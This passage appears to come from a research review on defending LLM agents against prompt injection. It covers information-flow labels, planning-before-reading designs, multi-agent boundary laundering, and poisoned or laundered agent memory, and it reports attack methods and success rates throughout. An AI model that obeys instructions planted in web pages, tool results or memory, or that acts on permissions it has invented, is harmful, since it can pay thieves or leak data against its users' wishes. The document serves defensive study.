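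Some users report that models confuse speakers even in conversations that nobody has attacked. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, software developer Dwyer (2026) describes sessions in which Claude wrote itself an instruction and then insisted that the user had given it. Dwyer first blamed the harness, but became less certain in an update to the post after readers reported similar errors with other interfaces and models, often near the input limit. Such anecdotes cannot establish whether the speaker label was wrong or the model misread a correct label.

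Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured the second problem directly. They placed identical web text between the markers for each role and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to real user messages placed between tool markers. Across four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the classifier gave these messages a 76 to 88% probability of being user text and at most 20% of being tool output. If the markers determined how a model represents text, the classifier should have identified the messages as tool output.

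This confusion also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file through text on a web page, the success rate rose from 2% when the model represented the planted command least strongly as user text to 70% when it did so most strongly. Stating that the text came from the user was enough to shift the model's internal representation, which is a reason to doubt that escaping one exact label will stop every imitation of it.

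Differences in the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the 0% for typed harnesses. A summariser can look at the surrounding document and report where a sentence came from, while an agent under attack has to avoid acting on it. Dabirsiaghi also used newer models and tried few wordings. The 60 successful trials with typed harnesses show that models can use role information when they have it, but not that they always will.

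Studies of conflicting instructions also find that typed roles have an uneven effect. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of instructions fixed and varied their position, role and text label in 14 open-weight models. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed an operator's policy less often when it was in the real system or developer role than when it was in a user message with a text label. The gap was 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model, with and without extended reasoning. The paper also cites *Control Illusion*, a 2025 benchmark by Geng and colleagues, in which phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user message influenced models more than the system role did.

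The effect of a role varies by model and by type of instruction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that three of eight models gave extra weight to the system role, two gave it none and three followed it less than expected. Gemma-3-27B, one of the two that gave it no extra weight, has no separate system role. Its chat template, which converts role-labelled messages into the model's input, merges the system text into the user's message. A harness can therefore store the role as a separate field and still lose it when the template is applied. In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), compliance with the higher-ranked instruction averaged 91.5% when that instruction restricted the arguments of a tool call, but 45.9% when the conflict was about the language of the reply.

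These studies measure which instruction a model follows, and a model may identify the speaker correctly and still follow the wrong instruction. Together with Ye and colleagues' measurements, they make it unwise to rely on a typed role that only a model reads. Fei and colleagues say their finding differs from role confusion because in compaction the label itself is wrong. Typed roles and a correctly labelled summary would fix that error, but a program would still have to enforce a payment limit.

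The stored messages are less help in Ana's case than in the rent example. She never typed an account number, so a program cannot work out from her own words which of the two accounts to pay.

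## Can software outside the model keep track of where text came from?

A program could still refuse to send money to the account number from the supplier's page if it had a record of where each number came from. With information-flow control, the harness's code keeps this record by labelling each piece of data as it arrives and working out a label for anything made from that data. The harness checks the labels before it runs a tool, and the language model never writes or edits them. Computer scientists have used the method since the 1970s to track secrets and untrusted input in ordinary programs.

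### The rule of the least trusted input

The simplest version has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rule for data z that a program derives from x and y:

ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

Here ℓ_x is the label of x, and the join operation ⊔ returns the less trusted of two labels, so T ⊔ T is T and T ⊔ U is U. A single untrusted input therefore makes the output untrusted.

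Suppose for now that a single harness runs Ana's whole errand. It labels her request T because it came through her login, and the invoice T because somebody at her company approved it. It labels the supplier's web page U because outsiders can change it. If a model summarises the request and the page together, the summary's label is T ⊔ U = U. The whole summary becomes untrusted, even a sentence that correctly repeats Ana's limit of 500 euros, because the harness cannot determine which words came from which source.

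A paraphrase cannot remove this label, because the harness computes it from the list of inputs and never reads the output. This is the method that Wu and Gong recommend against laundering, and they state its guarantee as

π(τ(d)) ⊇ τ(φ(d))

where φ(d) is the rewritten text, τ(φ(d)) is the set of restrictions it ought to carry, and π(τ(d)), the set the software passes on, always includes all of them. The method would prevent the losses that Hu measured for as long as the text stays in software that carries the label with it, which a memory store or another protocol may not do.

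The label records only where text came from, so a correct account number from the page is still marked untrusted, and text from the approved invoice is marked trusted even if it contains a typing error.

The same method can protect secrets if each document's label lists the people who may read it. A summary of two documents may then go only to people on both lists.

### How one web page taints a conversation

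An ordinary agent sends its whole conversation to the model at every step. Once the conversation includes one web page, everything the model writes is untrusted, including its decisions about which tools to call.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured how label checks affect task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which attackers can plant instructions in the data that agents read. When there was no attack, an ordinary agent running GPT-4o completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks without label checks and 20.0% with them.

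More precise tracking might help. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds which messages influenced an answer and has the model write the answer again using only those messages. But most work has gone into keeping untrusted text out of the planning conversation.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

In CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the interpreter that connects the two. The interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls, and tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it.

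A plan for the errand might look like this:

```
page = read_web_page(supplier)
account = quarantined_model("Find the account number", page)
pay(account, 480)
```

The privileged model never reads the page, so an instruction there to email the company's files to a stranger can't add that step to the plan. But a hacked page can still supply a thief's account number, and the program's third line would send the payment there. The program would then be using its valid authority for the wrong party, as Hardy's compiler did.

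CaMeL therefore runs a policy before each tool call, a small function that inspects the arguments and their tags and allows or refuses the call. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that fits the errand:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path through the program". The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. The payment in the plan above breaks the rule because its account number comes from the page. A plan that used the account number on the invoice would pass.

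CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches the call. CaMeLoT, a 2026 extension, checks rules like this one against the plan before anything runs. If a path through the plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which can try another plan. It simplifies loops to make the check possible, so it may reject some safe plans.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with newer models. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 attempts at ordinary tasks (37.5%) on each of the two models tested, about half its rate with the policies off. Garby and colleagues have a competing design, so they have a stake in the result, but they report a similar drop for TypeGuard, another group's system. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without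 its policies and 8 with them, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

Their analysis also separates what the plan prevents from what the labels prevent. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests, the attack needed a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task would never contain. Planning before reading generally stops these attacks without any labels. In the other 47, the attack could succeed using only the planned steps, as it could in Ana's case.

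The protection from planning had one exception. When a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents could then determine which branch ran. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off.

Errors in the tracking code can also lose labels. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking could miss information that leaks through a branch the program did not take, or through a retry loop outside the interpreter. CaMeL has no formal proof ruling out such gaps. Garby and colleagues offer an alternative, LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value carries a label. A computer-checked proof covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent runs. The proof still depends on developers labelling the sources correctly and putting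 checks on the sensitive tools.

### FIDES: hiding data during planning

A plan written in advance cannot easily adapt to what the agent finds. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time but hides untrusted data from it:

1. When a tool returns data, the harness compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation.
2. If a field is less trusted than the conversation, the harness stores its value in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, such as "#page_0".
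3. The model can pass that name to another tool. The harness then inserts the real value, which keeps its original label.
4. If the model needs information from the hidden text, it can send a question to a quarantined model, whose answer goes into another variable. It can also open a variable and read it, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

The harness checks a policy before each tool call. Typically, it allows a consequential action only if the model based that choice on trusted information, and it sends data only to people who are allowed to read it.

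In tests with GPT-4o, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, AgentDojo recorded three successes, but Costa and colleagues say all three were scoring errors and count none.

Costa and colleagues ran their test under favourable conditions. They labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it, so no attack could come through a field wrongly marked as trusted. The policies they tested also did not check the labels of a tool's arguments. Under such a policy, the model could decide to pay because Ana asked it to, then pass the hidden account number to the payment tool, so whoever hacked the page could still choose the payee. Their paper also describes a stricter policy that requires trusted arguments, which would block this payment.

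The checks reduced the number of tasks that agents completed, but FIDES usually lost less than an ordinary agent with checks:

| Tasks completed with GPT-4o, no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

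In travel, many tools could run safely in an untrusted conversation, so the checks didn't hurt the ordinary agent's performance. FIDES's performance suffered because GPT-4o handled variables badly, though a better model reduced that problem. Averaged over the four areas, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points higher when both used OpenAI's o1.

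Even a better model cannot complete every task that the policy blocks. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the agent has to choose its next step based on what it reads. Some of the blocked banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the policy is meant to prevent. A company that wants such tasks done has to decide which files its agents may take instructions from.

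The CaMeL paper has been peer reviewed, but the FIDES paper had not been when Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *From Agent Traces to Trust*.

### Who may turn untrusted data into trusted data?

Endorsement is the decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Without it, the agent can never act on anything new it learns from outside. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists principled rules for relaxing labels as an open need. It also lists faster tracking, because current methods add substantial running time.

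FIDES can endorse small answers automatically. It can add an answer's type to its label and rank types by how much information they can hold. A yes-or-no answer holds one bit, a choice from a fixed list holds a little more, and free text has no limit. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer but block untrusted free text.

For example, the planning model could use the quarantined model to check whether the account number on the page matches the one on the invoice. If the check finds a match, the agent pays the account on the invoice. A hacked page could then trigger or block a payment to the approved account, but it could not introduce a different account.

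The choice of question matters as much as the size of the answer. "Is the new account genuine?" also has a one-bit answer, and if a policy released the payment based on that answer, one bit would be all the thief needed. Costa and colleagues left restricted types out of their AgentDojo evaluation because most tasks did not need them, so the evaluation does not test them. Garby and colleagues object that when such an exception lets a value through, a reviewer cannot tell an intended use from a leak.

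Their own agent, Randori, requires the planning model to write each endorsement as an explicit command in the program before it reads any untrusted data. Randori completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and it resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had asked it to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

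Label tracking cannot stop that attack once the program has endorsed the file. Ana's company would face the same risk if an attacker swapped the invoice after approval and the harness kept labelling the file's contents as trusted. The approval would have to apply to the exact document that somebody checked.

A person can also make the decision. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, built a successor called PRUDENTIA. It gives the planning model the policies so that the model can look for a plan that complies with them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once instead of approving every action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items that each need a sensitive tool, the user answers one question instead of ten.

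With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. An ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3%. With o4-mini and no limit on questions, PRUDENTIA asked roughly 19 questions across all its completed tasks, while FIDES asked roughly 37. PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks in that setting, 73.2% to FIDES's 75.7%.

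Users should answer more carefully when they are asked fewer questions, because people who see constant security prompts start approving them without reading. But Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their experiments that users would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones, so the results do not show how often Ana would notice a false account number. They leave the design of the prompt to future work and suggest showing users the label and origin of the data. Ana needs to know that the account number came from the web page and differs from the one on the invoice, and a prompt that read "Pay 480 euros to this supplier?" would not tell her.

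### Labels from another organisation's software

In the full example, the checking agent belongs to another company, so no single harness has access to every message. Each company's harness keeps its own labels and has no access to the other company's messages except the ones it is sent.

Labels can disappear at such a boundary even if every agent uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, an agent that read a database of job applicants, and an agent that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

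The first two agents correctly treated the text as untrusted data. The coordinator then put the summary into its written request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the entire request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction as trusted and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that, under a mild assumption, protecting each agent separately cannot guarantee the safety of any such hierarchy of two or more agents if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

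Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into trusted instructions and labelled values derived from untrusted data. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instructions but cannot see the values. On a benchmark that extends AgentDojo to several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are so close that the benchmark is little help in estimating how often attackers could exploit the boundary, although the database example shows that they can. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest with the strongest models.

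This design works if the receiving agent can rely on the sender to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, which is reasonable when one company runs every agent. But if Ana's assistant put text from a web page in the instruction part, by mistake or because someone had compromised the assistant, the checking agent could not detect the error.

Wu and Gong add signatures. A small program beside each department's agent intercepts its messages and attaches a signed token containing a reference to the source, its labels and any restrictions. A receiving department can ask the source department whether a planned use is allowed and gets only a yes or no, so neither has to open its records to the other. On Wu and Gong's own benchmark of 200 scenarios, the system had an F1 score of 0.95 with the tokens and 0.53 without them. F1 penalises both missed violations and false alarms, and its maximum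 is 1.

The departments in that benchmark mostly belong to one organisation, which can set common rules for assigning labels. When a label comes from another company, a valid signature does not show that the label is right. The checking company might mark the supplier's website as trusted because it has dealt with the supplier for years, while Ana's company would never accept a web page as the source of a payee. Records that reveal tampering would give Ana's assistant better evidence of how the other agent reached its answer, but Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found few systems that reported having such records.

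A recipient can accept an "untrusted" label from almost any other system, since a false one at worst delays legitimate work, but a false "trusted" label could release money. The safe default is therefore to treat everything from outside as untrusted. Under that rule, the checking agent's answer cannot approve a new account number, however carefully its own harness tracked the sources, so somebody at Ana's company has to confirm the number.

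## Do labels survive in memory that agents keep or share?

The errand ends when Ana's company confirms or rejects the new account number. But the checking agent has also saved a note about the supplier in a memory that other agents read. Weeks later, one of them may use the note to pay the next invoice, without access to the web page or the earlier conversation. The label on the note is then the only sign that the number came from a page that outsiders can change.

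### How a note loses its source

A memory entry goes through four steps, and it can lose its source at any of them:

1. The agent's software writes the entry. At the end of a session, it usually gives a model the record of what happened and stores the facts that the model extracts. In the record, the account number is part of a tool result. In an extracted sentence such as "The supplier has a new account number", the source may be missing.
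2. The software merges the entry with older ones. If an older entry came from the approved invoice and the merged entry has room for only one source, the new number can end up with the invoice's label.
3. A later task retrieves the entry. The search usually looks for text that resembles the new request, so a label affects the result only if the software checks it separately.
4. The agent uses the entry. It passes the account number to the payment tool, which receives no record of the entry that supplied it.

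In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted instructions through this cycle. They added one malicious instruction to a single tool result, then gave the agent ordinary tasks in later sessions. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Later sessions sometimes retrieved the original entry and sometimes a later copy. A copy can arise when an agent follows the instruction and the memory software records what the agent did. Such a copy is harder to trace because it describes the agent's own conduct and may not mention the tool result.

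*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) separates evidence for a fact from evidence that the user authorised a particular use of it, because provenance does not establish permission.

### Laundering without a successful attack

Hu tested whether a warning survived one round of shortening by memory compressors. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to the record of an instruction's source, and whether an agent acts on the instruction in a later task. In their example, a web page contains an instruction for the agent to resume a certain workflow whenever it sets up a monitor. The model that writes the memory stores this as the user's own workflow. In a later session, the agent appears to have the user's support for an action that came only from the web page.

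Xu and colleagues measure laundering and attack success separately. The laundering rate is the share of malicious cases in which the stored memory presents outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. The attack success rate is the share in which the agent later carries out the unauthorised action. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, when the small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote the memories, the laundering rate was 0.990 and the attack success rate was 0.083.

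Counting only completed attacks would have made this memory look fairly safe, although nearly every malicious note in it had a false source. Those notes remain in the store, where another agent may act on them. When the larger Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories for the same tasks, 49% of the attacks succeeded.

The laundering rates apply to memory software that isn't designed to keep sources, because the prompt asked the model for helpful notes and did not ask it to track trust. Most of the models were also small. But in 1,046 cases derived from the traces of a 70-billion-parameter model, every attack succeeded against an undefended agent.

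Filtering the finished notes did little. One filter checked for signs of an untrusted source, but it did not change attack success in any of the four settings because summarisation had already removed those signs. Another checked for malicious content. It cut attack success from 93% to 20% on one set of synthetic cases, but it also blocked half of the legitimate actions. On a second set, in which the attacker used more indirect wording, it stopped none of the attacks.

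### A stored record and a check before each action

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), stores each memory as a record with six parts:

m = (c, s, τ, h, r, e)

The model writes only the content. The platform's code fills in the source, the trust level, the history of transformations, the risk labels, and a flag for content derived from outside. The six trust levels are, in order, "unknown", "external", "trusted tool", "user history", "user confirmed" and "system".

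PPMF applies the least-trusted-input rule to each claim in a memory instead of to the whole text:

auth(q, m) ⪯ min { auth(oᵢ) : oᵢ ∈ supp(q) }

Here q is a claim in memory m, such as an account number, and supp(q) is the set of observations that support it. The claim's authority cannot exceed that of the least trusted observation in this set. A note that combines Ana's 500-euro limit with the number from the supplier's page can therefore keep a high authority level for the limit and a low one for the number.

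Before a tool call, a program looks up the memories that supplied each important argument and takes the lowest trust level among them. It then compares that level with the one the action needs. Reading needs only "external", but a purchase needs "user confirmed". A payment to the number from the page would fail, even if the same note contained something that Ana had confirmed. Ana could raise the number's level by giving a confirmation that the platform records for that target and type of action.

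Neither the source records nor the check worked alone. When the model wrote remarks about sources into the notes but no program checked them, attacks succeeded in 97% of one set of synthetic cases, compared with 87% without the remarks. In the main comparison, the check without reliable records blocked every attack but also blocked every legitimate action. With both reliable records and the check, no attack succeeded and all the confirmed legitimate actions went through.

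Xu and colleagues found no successful attacks largely because of their definitions. They count an attack only if the user has not confirmed the action, and the check refuses high-risk actions that nobody has confirmed. Their tests with damaged records are more informative. When 20% of the provenance records were missing, there were still no successful attacks, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81%. When 10% of the confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The design moves the risk from the model's wording to the code that writes the records, which a company can at least inspect and restrict.

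### False permissions without an attacker

An agent's memory can also create a permission that the history does not support, even when nobody is trying to deceive the agent (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026, *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*). In one example, a buyer may spend up to 6,000 dollars on lunches and coffee from a caterer. An approver later restricts the permission to lunches. Then an accounting record, which has no power to change permissions, lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model that maintains the memory adds refreshments to the permission, and a later agent places a 6,000-dollar order for them.

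Cerruti and colleagues gave histories of this kind to seven models, which wrote the memories. Two other models then acted on requests using only the memory. The benchmark compared each action with a hidden ledger of the real permissions. A "one-shot" writer read the whole history at once, while an "incremental" writer saw only its previous memory and the newest events, as a long-running agent usually would. Averaged over purchasing, cybersecurity and finance, the results were:

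| Memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, one-shot | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Typed records, one-shot | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Free text, incremental | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Typed records, incremental | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Typed records, rebuilt from the full history every three updates | 4.3% | 96.0% |

Typed records did worst when the writer updated them incrementally. Here a model, rather than the harness, filled in the fields, so when it misread the history, it recorded a mistaken but correctly formatted permission.

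When a typed memory contained a false permission, the agents that read it acted on that permission in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers replaced the memory with a correct one, the agents acted as if the permission were real in one of 390 trials. A more careful agent at the point of payment would therefore help little if it had no other record to check.

In a further experiment, the researchers added a line to the history recording the agent's decision on each request, then had the writer update the memory from that history. A control received the same number of updates with neutral content. After three rounds, the writers had created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in the control. A line such as "Paid 480 euros to the supplier" could become a standing permission to pay the supplier.

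The larger effect was on legitimate work. By the third round, agents carried out legitimate requests at a rate 14.3 percentage points below the control, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points. In cybersecurity, the final memories held an average of 4.4 genuine permissions, compared with 5.8 in the control. Cerruti and colleagues have not identified which log lines caused the loss. For Ana, the more likely result of such a memory would be that a payment she had approved was not made.

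Checking sources removed many of the false permissions, but also many valid ones. A filter that kept a record only if all its cited sources had the power to grant permissions cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2%. It deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague, and kept records that named a real approver but got the scope wrong or ignored a later withdrawal. PPMF would have the same weakness, because it checks where a permission came from and not whether the stored version is still accurate.

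Rebuilding the memory from the full history worked better, but the writer had to read up to three times as much text. The timing of the rebuild also mattered. In a small purchasing test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading records and 48.1% when two incremental updates followed the rebuild. An agent that handles payments would do best to rebuild its memory just before it pays. The histories in all these tests were synthetic, so the rates may differ in real offices.

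### Binding authority to origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, asks which kinds of label an attacker can change. Louck calls a defence malleable if some transformation τ that the attacker can cause raises the authority of a memory x without genuine consent:

D(τ(x)) ⊐ D(x)

D(x) is the authority that the defence assigns to x. Louck identifies three such transformations and answers each with a rule in a design called TMA-NM:

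| Laundering channel | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Self-summary | The agent rewrites a web page as a note of its own | The note keeps the least trusted origin among its sources |
| Echo by a trusted tool | A trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied | The output is untrusted if any argument or memory passed into the call was untrusted |
| Repeated claims | An attacker plants the same claim in several places | Only independent trusted parties count as confirmation, and at least two must agree |

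A monitor outside the model records each memory entry's origin when it arrives, based on the channel it came through. User input and trusted tools may support actions. The agent's own notes may inform the agent but not support actions, and outside content may do neither on its own. This would block a permission that rests only on the agent's log, but it would not catch an approver's genuine permission that a model had recorded with the wrong scope.

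Under these rules, a payment to the new account could go ahead if the company's supplier register and the bank both confirmed the account number. Otherwise, Ana could authorise it with a single-use token that fixes the tool, the payee and the amount, so her approval of 480 euros to one account would not cover another account or a second payment.

Louck checked the design with TLA+, a language for describing systems so that a program can enumerate their possible states. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming parties. An untrusted memory could not authorise an action without confirmation in any of the model's 3,270 reachable states. The checker did find violations when the rules were based on content or on a record of derivation, and when the monitor did not record a memory's origin as it was written.

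A further check showed that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of entries and sessions, so that general claim has not been fully checked by computer.

All three results assume that the monitor labels every channel correctly and that an attacker cannot forge an origin or take over the user's approval channel. They also depend on the confirming parties being independent. In a test with three models, one compromised party could not get a false payment through, but two independent ones succeeded in 67% of cases. Two compromised parties from the same organisation also succeeded in 67% of cases when the monitor counted them separately, but in 0% when it treated them as one.

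The proofs concern an abstract model, but Louck also ran the monitor with Mem0, a widely used memory product that rewrites entries. Attacks succeeded in 50% of runs without the monitor and in none of the 96 runs with it. The monitor kept the origins in its own log, so Mem0's rewriting could not alter them.

### What the failed baselines show

In Louck's main comparison, over eight models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time with no defence and never with TMA-NM. A method that scores how trustworthy the content looks also let through 68%. Louck's version of a lineage method, which records what each entry derives from, let through 47%, mostly because it allowed an action whenever the derivation was unclear. A stricter version stopped attacks through self-summaries but not through trusted tools, and it blocked legitimate actions whose origin was uncertain. *MemLineage* (2026) is another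 lineage design, and its software signs entries with the keys of the user, agent or tool that wrote them.

The fourth comparison, modelled on CaMeL and FIDES, did no better than no defence. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) object in *PerMIT* that this baseline treats everything retrieved from memory as trusted. The result therefore applies to that configuration, not to every design based on information-flow control.

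The objection is sound. Louck states the assumption openly, and a system that discards its labels when it saves an entry has nothing to check when it reads the entry back. The comparison did not test FIDES with labels stored beside each memory, which would be a different system. Louck also accepts that unforgeable tokens tied to the origin would close the gap, and regards a design that used them as a form of TMA-NM. The experiment does show that good tracking within a session gives no protection in the next one unless the memory store keeps the labels.

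Jiang and colleagues' rival design, PerMIT, treats every tool's output as untrusted and, like FIDES, gives the planning model only a reference to it. To pay the account in the note, the agent would pass the reference to the payment tool. The harness would then show Ana the exact account number, its source and her original request. If she accepted, the harness would save a new, trusted copy for use with that tool and leave the original untrusted.

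Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this design. Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user accepted for that tool. The second property compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that have the same user input and random choices but different untrusted content:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

DT is the complete record of what the harness displayed and what the user decided, and Beh is the planning model's behaviour. If two runs have the same displays and decisions, hidden content cannot have made the model behave differently between them. The proof assistant Lean 4 has checked both properties for a single user and runs of any length. This is a stronger result than Louck's bounded enumeration.

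But the first property assumes that a user who accepts a value intends to use it with that tool. PerMIT also does not tie the approval to the rest of the transaction, so once Ana had accepted an account number for the payment tool, the agent could reuse it later with a different amount. Louck's single-use token is safer for payments, but the user has to answer more questions.

The experiments provide little evidence about how well people or models make these decisions. Even when the harness accepted every request, attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time on each of the four main models, so the 0% success rate that Jiang and colleagues report with model-based checkers is only a small improvement.

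### When several agents or users share the store

PPMF and TMA-NM protect the memory of a single agent, and neither was tested on memory shared between agents. When memory is shared, a label can be misread even if it stays intact. In the memory of Ana's agent, "user confirmed" means that Ana confirmed the entry, but an agent working for her colleague could read it as the colleague's confirmation. The label has to name the person who confirmed the entry and the use they had in mind.

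*MAP-Graph* (2026) gives each shared entry fields for its owner, the agents that may read it, its sources and the earlier memories it came from. Software can use the record of earlier memories to find an untrusted or revoked one that the entry's text does not reveal. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tracks who may read an entry, which version is current, where it came from and how it moves between agents. Its test program tries to trace how entries derive from one another in a running memory service, and the paper lists "provenance collapse" among the failures that such a service must prevent.

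There is still little evidence on how often labels survive in shared stores. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that work on shared memory rarely measures whether withdrawn entries disappear or whether information leaks between conversations. It also cites a study in which biased evaluations stored in a shared record influenced later agents at every contamination level tested. An accurate source label might not prevent this influence, because the evaluator could be a trusted part of the system.

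*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) tested a memory store shared by many users of one company's agent. The server signs the text, session number and time of each entry that arrives through the normal route. When an attacker inserted entries directly into the database, they produced false answers in 93 to 100% of trials without signatures and in none with them. But the server will also sign false information that a legitimate user gives the agent.

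Sharma limits the damage from signed entries by sampling. The software finds the 20 most relevant entries, draws five at random, and has the model answer from those. It repeats this five times and returns the majority answer. With one false entry among the 20, each draw includes it with probability 5/20 = 0.25. If every such draw gave a false answer, the chance of at least three false answers in five would be

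Σᵢ₌₃⁵ C(5, i) × 0.25ⁱ × 0.75⁵⁻ⁱ = 0.104

The observed rate was 8.0%, rising to 37.8% in a smaller store with one false entry among 11 candidates. The method reduces the influence of a lone false entry, but an 8% chance of paying a thief is too high for invoices, and a supplier's new account number may also appear in only one entry.

PerMIT has an extension for shared memory that counts confirmations by different users. An entry becomes "community-confirmed" for a tool once enough people have accepted its exact content, and later users can then use it without being asked. Each identity counts once. If an attacker controls f identities, the entry needs N endorsements, and each honest reviewer detects a false entry with probability at least q, the chance that it passes without a dispute is at most

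(1 − q)^(N − f)

For example, if an entry needs ten endorsements, three come from false identities and reviewers detect half of all false entries, the limit is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. A second term covers disputed entries, which go to a panel. Reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes, such as copies of one model, raise the risk.

Jiang and colleagues had communities of up to 90 agents build shared notes on solving telecom support problems. None of 12 planted instructions became community-confirmed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.80 on new tasks with the largest community's notes, compared with 0.65 without notes. It scored higher, 0.88, with notes that had not gone through the community's filter. Filtering may therefore make the notes less useful, although the two sets of notes also differed in content.

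Telecom advice suits this method because many agents face the same problem and can judge whether a solution makes sense. A supplier's account number is harder to review because few of the agents that read the checking agent's note could tell the real account from a thief's. Ten endorsements would add no evidence if the agents had all consulted the same hacked page.

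## Does the user's identity survive delegation from agent to agent?

Even a correct account number does not show the payment service who wants the money sent. When the checking agent calls the payment tool, the company that runs the tool has to decide whose permission applies. If the payment goes wrong, somebody will have to work out from the company's log who was responsible. Both the decision and the investigation depend on the credential that the agent presents.

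### Impersonation, delegation and acting alone

Many online services handle such credentials with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. An authorisation server checks who is asking and issues a token, and the service accepts tokens only from authorisation servers it trusts. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), also known as RFC 8693, added a way for a program to exchange one token for another. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation.

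With impersonation, the checking agent gets a token that identifies only Ana. Within the limits of that token, the payment service cannot tell the agent from her. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both of them. An agent can also use a credential of its own and act for nobody else. The payment service's log would differ in each case:

| How the agent acts | Whom the token identifies | Log entry |
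|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Ana | Ana paid 480 euros |
| Delegation | Ana and the checking agent | The checking agent paid 480 euros for Ana |
| Only as itself | The checking agent | The checking agent paid 480 euros |

If the money had gone to a thief, the impersonation log would point to Ana, although she never saw the new account number. Impersonation need not give the agent more power than delegation, because the authorisation server can restrict the token to a narrow task or a short period, but it makes it harder to establish who was responsible. The token may have a separate field for the program that requested it, which could help an investigator, but that field does not show that the program was acting for someone else.

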